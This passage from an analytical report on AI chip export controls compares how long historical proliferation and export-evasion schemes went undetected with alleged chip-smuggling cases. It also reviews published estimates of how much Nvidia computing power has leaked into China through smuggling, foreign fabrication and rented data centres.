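Harrington and Wei suggest that their model could apply to drug gangs and counterfeiting rings, because it requires only that conspiracies end and come to light partly by chance. Chip smuggling fits that description, and it also depends on false paperwork and on several people keeping quiet. Sometimes one of them talks, as Kumagai did to CoCom and an anonymous informant did in Singapore.

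But smuggling has no victim who is losing money. A defrauded employer has a reason to check its accounts, and a cartel's customers have a reason to complain about prices. The seller, broker and buyer in a chip-smuggling scheme all gain, and the government it harms is not a party to the sale. The 24-month median for frauds that the victim did not notice is therefore a better comparison than the overall median of 12 months.

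Protection by a foreign state widens the difference in how easily schemes are discovered. Employees who call a fraud hotline risk their jobs, but Iran executed Alireza Akbari, whom Western officials credit with the intelligence on Fordow. American investigators also cannot search a data centre in China. Schemes run by people within reach of arrest are therefore much easier to discover than schemes run entirely abroad, so known cases understate how long schemes usually last. If half of all schemes had a hazard rate of 0.4 a year and the other half 0.05, and both kinds had started at a steady rate for four years, about 84 per cent of the known schemes would be of the easily discovered kind.

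Cartel studies also treat discovery as the end of the offence, since a convicted cartel normally stops. Li Fangwei, by contrast, kept selling to Iran for at least eight years after the United States first sanctioned his company. Cartel rates can therefore help estimate the detection lag of a smuggling scheme, but not its response lag. Smuggling schemes are also harder to count, because a smuggler who closes one shell company and opens another may appear in the records as two short schemes.

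With these reservations, the borrowed rates give a range for the share of chip-smuggling schemes that the authorities would have discovered by now. In the model with a four-year window and scheme starts growing at 0.5, that share is about 18 per cent at a cartel-like hazard rate of 0.15 and 52 per cent at the employee-fraud rate of 0.69. The 25 per cent detection rate assumed in some estimates of smuggled chips would need a hazard rate of about 0.23. The lower half of the range is more believable, because smuggling has no victim who checks the accounts, and cartel rates include cartels that collapsed by themselves.

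These percentages are shares of schemes, not of chips. Embezzlement can stay hidden in a ledger for years, but smuggled chips have to cross borders, and customs officers have a chance to inspect each shipment. If each shipment carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery, a smuggler who sends five a year has about a 5 per cent risk of discovery in that year, and one who sends fifty has about 39 per cent. Large smugglers should therefore be overrepresented among the known cases, and the authorities may have discovered a larger fraction of the chips than of the schemes. Good disguises weaken this effect, as Company-1's alleged purchases under its own name suggest.

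## The cases side by side, how long they lasted and what ended them

Twenty-one schemes have enough public dates to compare. Each has one row in the table except Iran, which has three because inspectors learned of its unreported uranium, Natanz and Fordow at different times. For a state programme, the end date is the day the secrecy ended, since Iran kept running its plants openly afterwards.

| Scheme | Type | Start | First warning | Public exposure | End | Revealed by | Stopped by |
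|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | company | April 1981 | December 1985 | March 1987 | July 1984 | insider's letter | order complete |
| ZTE | company | January 2010 | March 2012 | March 2012 | January 2016 | journalists | federal investigation, probably |
| Huawei and Skycom | company | 2010 | December 2012 | December 2012 | 2014 | journalists | not public |
| Cadence | company | February 2015 | February 2021 at the latest | by July 2025 | September 2020 | not public | not public |
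| Bosch | company | September 2020 | not public | 2026 | September 2024 | not public | not public |
| TSMC dies, through Sophgo | company | 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | teardown | supplier's cut-off |
| Khan's exports | network | early 1987 | 1989 | February 2004 | February 2004 | intelligence | seizure, then policy changes |
| Li Fangwei | network | 2006 or earlier | June 2006 | June 2006 | 2014 or later | not public | nothing known |
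| Sihai Cheng | network | 2009 | May 2012 | by February 2014 | 2012 | not public | accomplice's arrest |
| Emily Liu (alleged) | network | May 2007 | July 2017 | July 2017 | July 2020 | not public | not public |
| Bahram Ostovari (alleged) | network | May 2018 | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 | not public | arrest |
| Iraq's enrichment | state | 1981 | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | inspectors | defeat in war |
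| Iran's unreported uranium | state | 1991 | early 2003 | June 2003 | October 2003 | inspectors | Iran's admission |
| Natanz | state | 2001 | December 2001 | August 2002 | February 2003 | intelligence | inspectors' visit |
| Fordow | state | late 2006 | April 2008 | September 2009 | September 2009 | intelligence | Iran's declaration |
| Syria's reactor | state | 2001 | spring 2007 | September 2007 or later | September 2007 | intelligence | air strike |
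| ALX Solutions (alleged) | chips | October 2022 | July 2025 | August 2025 | July 2025 | not public | search and arrests |
| Janford Realtor (alleged) | chips | September 2023 | by November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 | not public | stopped shipment |
| Hao Global | chips | October 2024 | October 2025 at the latest | December 2025 | May 2025 | not public | not public |
| Supermicro servers | chips | October 2023 | August 2025 | March 2026 | August 2025 | not public | official hold |
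| Taiwan servers (alleged) | chips | 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | not public | detentions |

Seagate is missing because it sold to Huawei openly, and Megaspeed is missing because no court has tested the claims about it. The Earthmade Computer case has no public start date, and neither does the case in Lester (2026), *US charges three people with export control violations*, which concerns an attempt to send chips from California to China.

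### Lags by type

The medians below are in years. A date given only as a year is treated as the middle of that year, and a lag with only an upper or lower limit is treated as equal to that limit.

| Type | Schemes | Detection lag, median (range) | Response lag, median (range) | Lifetime, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 6 | 2.5 (0.8 to 6.0) | under 0.1 (−1.4 to 3.8) | 4.0 (0.8 to 6.0) |
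| Trading networks | 5 | 5.0 (2.3 to 10.2) | 3.0 (0 to 14.6) | 8.0 (3 to 16.9) |
| State programmes | 5 | 5.8 (0.4 to 11.6) | 0.7 (0 to 1.4) | 6.2 (1.6 to 12.3) |
| Chip smuggling | 5 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.8) | none shown | 1.8 (0.6 to 2.8) |

Trading networks and state programmes took about equally long to detect, but governments then dealt with the state programmes much faster, probably because a plant cannot relocate as a trader can.

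With so few schemes of each type, one disputed date can move a median by years.

| Disputed date | Median it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: first warning in April 2000, not 1989 | networks' detection lag | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Skycom: start in 2007, not 2010 | companies' detection lag | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Toshiba Machine: end in May 1987, not July 1984 | companies' response lag | under 0.1 | 1.4 |
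| Fordow: start in 2002, not late 2006 | state programmes' detection lag | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Supermicro: first warning in October 2024, not August 2025 | chip detection lag | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The Khan date matters most. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 invasion, reported that by early 2000 intelligence had shown Khan discussing nuclear sales to countries of concern. This fits the later date for understanding the network as a whole, though it doesn't rule out the 1989 reports about Iran. The Skycom date is nearly as hard to settle. American prosecutors allege that Huawei employees began lying about the company in 2007, but the dollar payments in Meng's statement begin only in 2010.

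The detection lag in Iraq's row is uncertain. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes a 1992 judgment that Western agencies knew Iraq wanted to enrich uranium but watched its centrifuges and completely missed its calutrons, which separate uranium with magnets. The paper questions whether a programme with 10,000 or more staff and a cost of over $10 billion could have stayed hidden for so long, and suggests that governments concealed what they knew. It bases this on implausibility and cites no dated warning. If a Western agency did recognise the programme after, say, three years, the median detection lag for state programmes would fall from 5.8 years to three.

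### What revealed the schemes, and what stopped them

| Cause | Schemes it revealed | Schemes it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders and defectors | 1 | 0 |
| Intelligence agencies | 4 | 0 |
| Inspections | 2 | 1 |
| Journalism | 2 | 0 |
| Product analysis | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier cutting off the customer | 0 | 1 |
| Interdiction of a shipment | 0 | 1 |
| Arrests, searches, investigations and official orders | 0 | 6 |
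| Change of policy by a government involved | 0 | 3 |
| War or air strike | 0 | 2 |
| Scheme had delivered its order | 0 | 1 |
| Not public, or no known end | 11 | 6 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair counts as an insider's disclosure because of Kumagai's letter, but King's College London acknowledges that it may have been discovered for more than one reason. Fordow counts as an intelligence discovery because Akbari's information reached Britain secretly. If he counted as an insider instead, insiders would have revealed two schemes and intelligence agencies three.

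Intelligence agencies revealed more schemes than any other known source, but in all four cases something else ended the scheme. A chain of events ended the Khan network. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the CIA penetrated the Malaysian company that was making the parts, which led to the seizure of the *BBC China*. Libya's renunciation followed, so the table lists a change of policy as what ended Khan's exports, though interdiction would be an equally defensible category. Arrests could not have ended the network, because at least two-thirds of it was legitimate and broke no law, according to an estimate by Corera quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2006).

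One reason evasions continue after they are revealed is that agencies often know things they cannot prove. *The Toshiba Case*, written by a CIA analyst, complains that officials confused an intelligence case with a legal one, and describes a Pentagon official asking the CIA to publish and brief only what it could prove in court. An agency that did this would warn governments later, but its warnings would be easier to act on.

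Press reports don't always stop an evasion either. ZTE's sales and Skycom's payments both continued after Reuters reported on them. Penalties often come too late to stop the evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists its $95 million penalty on Cadence among its landmark cases of fiscal year 2025, but the last illegal export was in September 2020.

Arrests, searches and official orders stopped six schemes, more than any other known cause. In most of these, the authorities could reach someone the scheme depended on, such as the supplier's employee who helped Cheng. Nobody has published what first revealed any of the five chip schemes, so the discovery counts in the table reflect older schemes. Tips expose workplace fraud more often than anything else does. If smuggling is similar, informants probably explain several of the 11 discoveries whose cause is unknown.

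### Ordinary prosecutions

These medians may be distorted by fame, because reporters and historians prefer schemes that ran for a long time or did great harm. The Department of Justice's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, and Sanctions-Related Criminal Cases* (2019) provides a check because it describes many defendants who never became well known. Its entries from June 2017 to November 2019 include 21 that concern exports of controlled or embargoed equipment and give dates for both the start and the end of the conduct. That count excludes cases purely about firearms, stolen trade secrets or bank payments, and one that ended in an acquittal. About a third of the 21 were still unproven allegations in 2019. The department calls its list a selection, so this is not a random sample.

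The goods included carbon fibre, underwater microphones, aircraft parts and night-vision scopes. In one case that closely resembles chip smuggling, prosecutors alleged that Johnny Tourino, a Californian, sent controlled computer servers to an Iranian bank from January 2014 to July 2017 while telling the manufacturer that they were for Kuwait and Slovenia.

The schemes in the sample lasted a median of 2.4 years, with a range from seven months to 6.4 years. The median for the 15 well-known schemes from before the chip controls is 6.0 years, more than twice as long, which suggests that long schemes are more likely to become well known. Small schemes can also last. Behrooz Behroozian of Ohio exported pipeline parts to Iran for more than a decade, at a profit of $35,000 to $40,000 a year. His case is not in the sample because the summary gives no exact end date.

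Detection lags differ less between ordinary cases and well-known ones. The department seldom dates its first suspicion, so the best available measure is the time from the start of a scheme to the first dated official act, usually an arrest, charge or plea. The median is 3.9 years, against 4.7 years from start to first warning for the 13 older well-known schemes with a known detection lag. The true detection lag for ordinary cases must be lower, since agents investigate before they arrest. William Ali, a New Zealand resident who wanted missile-grade accelerometers for a buyer in China, e-mailed suppliers in April 2015. Investigators heard of it, and an undercover agent dealt with him for a year before his arrest. The detection lag was close to zero, and nearly the whole lifetime of the scheme was response lag.

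In 16 of the 21 cases, the last dated offence came before the first dated official act. Usama Hamade and two others allegedly sent drone parts to the Lebanese group Hizballah until December 2013, but the US Justice Department announced the charges only in February 2018. The summary does not show whether agents were watching by 2013 or learned of the shipments later.

A larger sample would help, and the raw material for one exists. Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, coded 816 Commerce Department documents on American export violations from 2007 to 2022. About 70 per cent of the 1,397 item-and-route combinations in them went straight from the United States to the final country, so most violations that officials catch are simpler than the famous schemes, which usually went through a third country. The fields that Starks lists include goods, routes and penalties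 but not when the conduct began or ended, so we can't yet calculate lags from the dataset.

### How much of the gap is real

Iraq's enrichment stayed hidden for about a decade, whereas the five chip schemes were discovered after one to three years. Some of that difference arises because chip schemes that are still hidden are missing from the data, and the older cases can be used to estimate how much.

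Suppose a control began four years ago and schemes to evade it have started at an even pace since. A scheme that takes one year to detect would have a three-in-four chance of being known by now, one that takes three years would have a one-in-four chance, and one that takes five years would have none. Weighting the older cases by these chances shows how they would look from the position chip investigators are in today.

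| Set of schemes | Median detection lag, all known cases | Median after a four-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Older well-known schemes (13) | 4.7 years | about 2 years |
| Ordinary prosecutions (21) | 3.9 years | about 1.5 years |
| Chip smuggling (5) | not yet observable | 1.8 years |

The chip median falls between the four-year medians of the two older sets, so truncation alone could account for the whole gap between the chip cases and the older ones. Only about 24 per cent of the schemes in each older set would have come to light within four years. If chip smuggling has been growing, the older sets' four-year medians would be shorter still, and detection of the chip schemes would look slow. Five chip cases are too few to rule out a real difference in either direction, but they do not support the idea that American authorities now detect schemes faster than before.

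Response lags also differ by type of evidence, and the chip figures are probably wrong. All six schemes that intelligence agencies or journalists revealed continued for at least several months after the first warning. Court files on the chip schemes show no such delay, most likely because they leave out officials' earlier suspicions. The real detection lags for chips may therefore be shorter than 1.8 years and the response lags longer by the same amount, which would leave the lifetimes unchanged.

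Evidence from outside prosecutions suggests that some evasions last longer than the chip cases. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* describes Western components in a Russian cruise missile that seem to date from 2018 and 2019, years after the 2014 controls. Investigators could examine them only because the missile was used in Ukraine in 2022. CSIS adds that Russia probably acquired most of the American microelectronics in its weapons before 2014, so the late parts don't show how large the evasion was. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, but that uncovering its illegal activity may take years, if it happens at all.

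Undiscovered cases probably bias the record of state programmes less. Baker concedes that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret, but gives reasons to expect few of them. States often want nuclear weapons for deterrence, which requires others to know about them, and a new leader may reveal what a predecessor hid. Neither reason applies to chip smugglers. Allison and Herzog base their model of covert weapons attempts partly on IAEA assessments that put the probability of detection at about 90 per cent. That figure is consistent with the long lags in the table, because a programme found after ten years still counts as detected.

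A better test will be possible in October 2030, when the chip controls will be eight years old. If chip schemes go undetected for as long as the schemes in the ordinary prosecutions did, the median detection lag among known cases should have risen to nearly three years by then. If it is still below two years and the number of new schemes has not been growing quickly, the authorities are probably finding chip smugglers faster than they found earlier evaders.

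## Estimates of how many AI chips have leaked

Dated cases can show how long smugglers escaped notice, but they don't give a total because they leave out the chips that nobody traced. Analysts can estimate the total by adding up the known cases and dividing by a guess at the share that has been discovered, or by looking for signs of the trade in China, in sellers' stock and customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) combines an estimate from known cases with one from sellers. It covers chips and servers physically moved into China by the end of 2025 and excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

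### Scaling up the known cases

The estimate starts from a list of public allegations made in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI left out shipments known to have failed. The twelve entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, since each of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 2.5 H100e. Supermicro's alleged diversions account for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total, while the smallest entry involves a student with six A100s.

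Some of these chips may never have reached China, so the model adjusts the count downward. For Supermicro, it assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion got through. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, but they also allege that the buyer could not have stored or used everything it ordered and that most of it went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, supports this by arguing that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand, where the buyer reportedly operated, has only a few hundred in total. For Megaspeed, the model assumes that anywhere from none to all of 50,000 missing chips went to China. It then keeps about 80 per cent of the remainder, with a 90 per cent range of 61 to 94, as a general allowance for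 mistaken reporting.

The last step is to divide the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that had been discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch AI ran these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The median was about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A hand calculation using the midpoints gives a similar but somewhat higher figure. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 is 106,000, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is about 55,000, and the other ten entries add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Keeping 80 per cent of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

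Most of that range comes from the detection rate. Holding the 153,000 fixed and changing only the rate gives these totals:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled by end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 15% | 1.0 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The table includes a 60 per cent row because Epoch AI gives two ranges: 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, and 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent, in a footnote. The two medians are nearly the same, so the discrepancy affects only the lowest plausible total.

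Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, because some smuggling must have gone unreported. But its own diversion model implies roughly a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000, if the lower half of the model's distribution has the usual lognormal shape. This is mainly because the detection rate may be well above 25 per cent.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

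Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate on the detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It chose these over drug smuggling, arguing that chip smuggling resembles financial fraud and that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, since a seized invoice can reveal two years of sales rather than a single shipment.

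The comparison is still weak in places. The fraud figure matches the best estimate of Dyck and colleagues, but that estimate is an upper limit and covers large American companies with auditors and published accounts. American investigators also cannot demand records from a buyer in Shenzhen as a tax office can from a taxpayer. Both differences suggest a detection rate below 25 per cent for chips. However, the authorities probably find a larger share of chips than of schemes, because large smugglers are easier to catch. The hazard rates for cartels and employee fraud implied that 18 to 52 per cent of chip schemes would be known by now, which would put the total between about 290,000 and 850,000 H100e.

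Using a single detection rate for all schemes is also a problem when two of them dominate the list. It in effect adds three more undetected diversions the size of the Supermicro one. If reporters and officials had instead found half of the computing power moved by very large schemes and a tenth of what small traders moved, the total would be about 500,000 H100e. That is close to the original estimate, but nearly half of it would have moved in small shipments, which call for different enforcement.

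Two developments since April affect the calculation in opposite directions. The first concerns Megaspeed. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, removing Megaspeed lowers the hand calculation from 610,000 to about 435,000.

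The second is much larger. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a senior Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relies on two people who know her. That is more than the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's entire list. If the claim is true, covers the same years and does not overlap with the other cases, the public allegations come to almost 400,000 chips, against Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. In that case, either most of the smuggling has already become public or the total is much higher than the median. The claim is anonymous and has no clear dates, so it is not enough to tell which. Some of the 240,000 chips may also be the ones missing from Megaspeed.

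### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's parallel estimate begins with the people who sell smuggled chips in China. Such sales are legal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11.

Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of chips pass through dealers, which raises the estimate to about 145,000.

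The estimated number of sellers has a wider range for 2025, 20 to 200, because fewer reporters were counting them. The model also allows for bigger sellers between April and July, when the US ban on the H20 was in effect and Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China in those months, about $400 million through one dealer, Gate of the Era. Altogether, the seller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

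Epoch AI then averaged draws from its two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on allegations, and got a median of 660,000 H100e with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It is nearer the higher estimate despite the weighting, because averaging draws from two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

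Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, so that its high end is five and a half times its low end instead of about nine times. This would be justified if the estimates had unrelated errors, but they share some sources. Five dealers appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the servers in the *Financial Times* story may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

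### Estimates that share their data

The seller method came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation models two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order directly from server makers and re-export part of what they buy. Nine months later, the Supermicro indictment described a scheme similar to the second route.

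CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers can advertise the same chips, and a seller can advertise chips they don't yet have, so the listings are better evidence that an open market exists than of how large it is.

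*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) had entered China illegally, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it must be from 2026 because it uses the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each as one H100e, and added its own simulation for 2025. The indictment alone raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

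| H100e smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (Epoch AI's conversion) | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | not estimated | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | not estimated | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates in the three columns are closely related, so their rough agreement mostly shows that analysts who read the same articles reached similar conclusions. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is a slightly inflated version of CNAS's, because Epoch AI reads about a third of CNAS's mix as older A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI's seller model uses CNAS's ranges, and both of the later estimates rely on the same indictment. Much of the gap for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200.

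Later sources that repeat these estimates add no new evidence. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites one estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e or Epoch AI's 466,000 chips. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its database of chip ownership, so any total for China drawn from that database since then already includes the 660,000.

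Estimating how much computing China needs provides a more independent check. A companion article in ChinaTalk adds up the work Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to surveillance cameras, and arrives at about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Allowing for idle time and adding a pool for training gives a minimum of 558,000 installed. The article's final estimate is 2.8 million, almost exactly the newsletter's count of supply, based on the assumption that only a fifth of all the chips China owns or rents are working at any moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million if a tenth were working and 1.9 million if three-tenths were. Because the result depends on this assumption, the match is weak evidence for the supply count. It is also not evidence of smuggling in particular, since legal purchases and Chinese-made chips could cover the 558,000 minimum more than twice over.

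A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's count of supply (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count inside China is 1.8 million with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without. The official figure falls between the two, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

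### Malaysian exports and Chinese imports

Customs records offer evidence that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Both countries normally record goods that move between them, so a large difference between their records can reveal a hidden flow. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

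The $3.2 billion difference fits smuggling because only the exporter has a reason to lie. A Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by receiving the servers, but an exporter in Malaysia may be breaking American rules and, since 2025, Malaysian ones, which require a permit for shipping American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one method, in which servers from another Asian country were listed as electric components in their papers. Such a shipment adds to the difference if the Chinese buyer declares it as servers. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the manufacturer said it had sent the server to Malaysia before it turned up in China.

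In Epoch AI's list, the two largest cases that involved only H100s work out to about $25,000 per H100e, and the Supermicro case to about $18,000. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or about 20% to 27% of the 660,000. The number would be lower if the importers declared black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high. Epoch AI assigns $1.7 billion to Megaspeed's missing chips, so even if all of them went to China, they would explain only about half of the gap.

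Such gaps can have innocent causes. China, like most countries, records imports by where goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a Hong Kong trader may count as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Customs categories for computers also cover machines without AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier. Malaysia was building real data centres then, so most of those machines may still be there. The gap is good evidence that Malaysia was a major route, but it is a poor measure of how many chips passed through.

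Searches of records that name the chips have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public data, found trade records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found Chinese procurement records showing that universities and research institutes bought another 56 chips for $1.7 million. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which is surely right because they include only chips named in documents.

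### Legal purchases, foreign factories and rented computing

Some of the ways Chinese companies obtain foreign computing power count as leakage, but legal purchases do not. ChinaTalk estimates these at about 460,000 H100e, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that comes from the roughly 1.5 million H20s China bought. The H100e figure understates how well H20s run models, because they have fast memory. The estimate of legal purchases is more certain than the others because Nvidia and AMD report their sales.

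It does not include the H200s that Washington has approved since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of these have entered mainland China. At that number, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter would work out to $60,000 a chip, more than twice the price of an H100 in the two largest H100-only smuggling cases. So either the estimate is low or many of the chips Nvidia billed for were still outside the mainland. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would add more computing power than all the earlier legal purchases.

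Smuggling estimates omit chips made abroad through an intermediary, but these are also leakage. The main case is the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which ended up in Huawei's processors. They were enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million working Ascend 910Cs. At ChinaTalk's conversion of about 0.77 H100e each, that is 580,000 to 840,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei could reach that total only with enough memory, so the amount in use is lower.

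Early estimates were far smaller. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that later counted 2.9 million dies, at first described thousands of wafers and called the volume low compared with production in China. A wafer holds about a hundred dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take nearly 30,000 wafers. The firm also wrote that many other Chinese design companies had obtained wafers for Huawei, and no public estimate covers those. ChinaTalk counts all of Huawei's Ascends, about 700,000 H100e, as homegrown, so some of what it counts as Chinese production is leakage from Taiwan.

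Rented computing is the largest channel and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known or reported cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, the biggest being one that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It based ranges for other data centres on tender documents and press reports, and used a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. It also asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, but none would say. Customs records would not help because the chips never enter China, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, not who uses them.

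| Channel | Latest estimate, H100e | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | yes |
| Bought legally, before the H200 approvals | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | no |
| Licensed H200s since December 2025 | about 40,000 | no |
| TSMC dies in Huawei processors | 580,000 to 840,000 at most | yes |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | mostly not, until 19 November 2026 |

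The 1.03 million therefore describes a channel that the controls mostly permitted. Under the November 2026 rule, large unlicensed rentals will count as leakage.

People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them to train large models, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that the delay should not matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about the delay, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre.

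Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected fingerprints of Blackwell chips in models from Chinese companies, but a lab could leave the same fingerprints with smuggled chips in Shanghai or rented ones in Johor. Financing documents can be more specific about how a lab got its chips. Grunewald cites Chinese filings that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

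Some chips could appear in two rows of the table. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so chips in its Malaysian data centre count as rented computing, but any taken from there to Shenzhen count as smuggled. The correct row for its 50,000 disputed chips, about 111,000 H100e, depends on whether Nvidia's second count was right.

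## Forecasting how much frontier compute will leak

Estimates of smuggled chips stop at the end of 2025. Forecasting later years means converting detection lags into numbers of chips, which requires some algebra and several uncertain assumptions. The most important are about how fast smugglers ship and how soon they resume after being stopped.

### What one scheme leaks

Suppose a scheme ships r H100e a year, authorities discover hidden schemes at a hazard rate of h per year, and shipments continue for a response lag of d years after the first warning. Discovery takes 1/h years on average, so the average scheme runs for 1/h + d years and leaks r(1/h + d) H100e.

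If r = 60,000, h = 0.5 and d = 1, then on average a scheme runs for three years and leaks 180,000 H100e. This value of r is roughly the throughput of the alleged Supermicro scheme, which moved 106,000 H100e in 22 months if three-quarters of Company-1's purchases reached China.

| Change | Detection lag | Response lag | Average leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 1 year | 180,000 H100e |
| Halve the detection lag | 1 year | 1 year | 120,000 |
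| Halve the response lag | 2 years | 6 months | 150,000 |
| Halve both | 1 year | 6 months | 90,000 |

Halving the longer lag always saves more than halving the shorter one. Here the detection lag is longer, but for a trader like Li Fangwei the response lag would be.

How much any single scheme leaks depends heavily on chance. With these inputs, half of all schemes would leak less than 143,000 H100e, and one in ten would leak more than 336,000. Some schemes would also end on their own. If they do so at a rate of 0.2 a year, the average leak falls to about 129,000 H100e.

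### When shipments grow

If a scheme's throughput starts at r and grows at a continuous rate k, then after t years it ships re^(kt) a year, and the chance it is still hidden is e^(−ht). Integrating the product over all t gives an average leak before discovery of r/(h − k).

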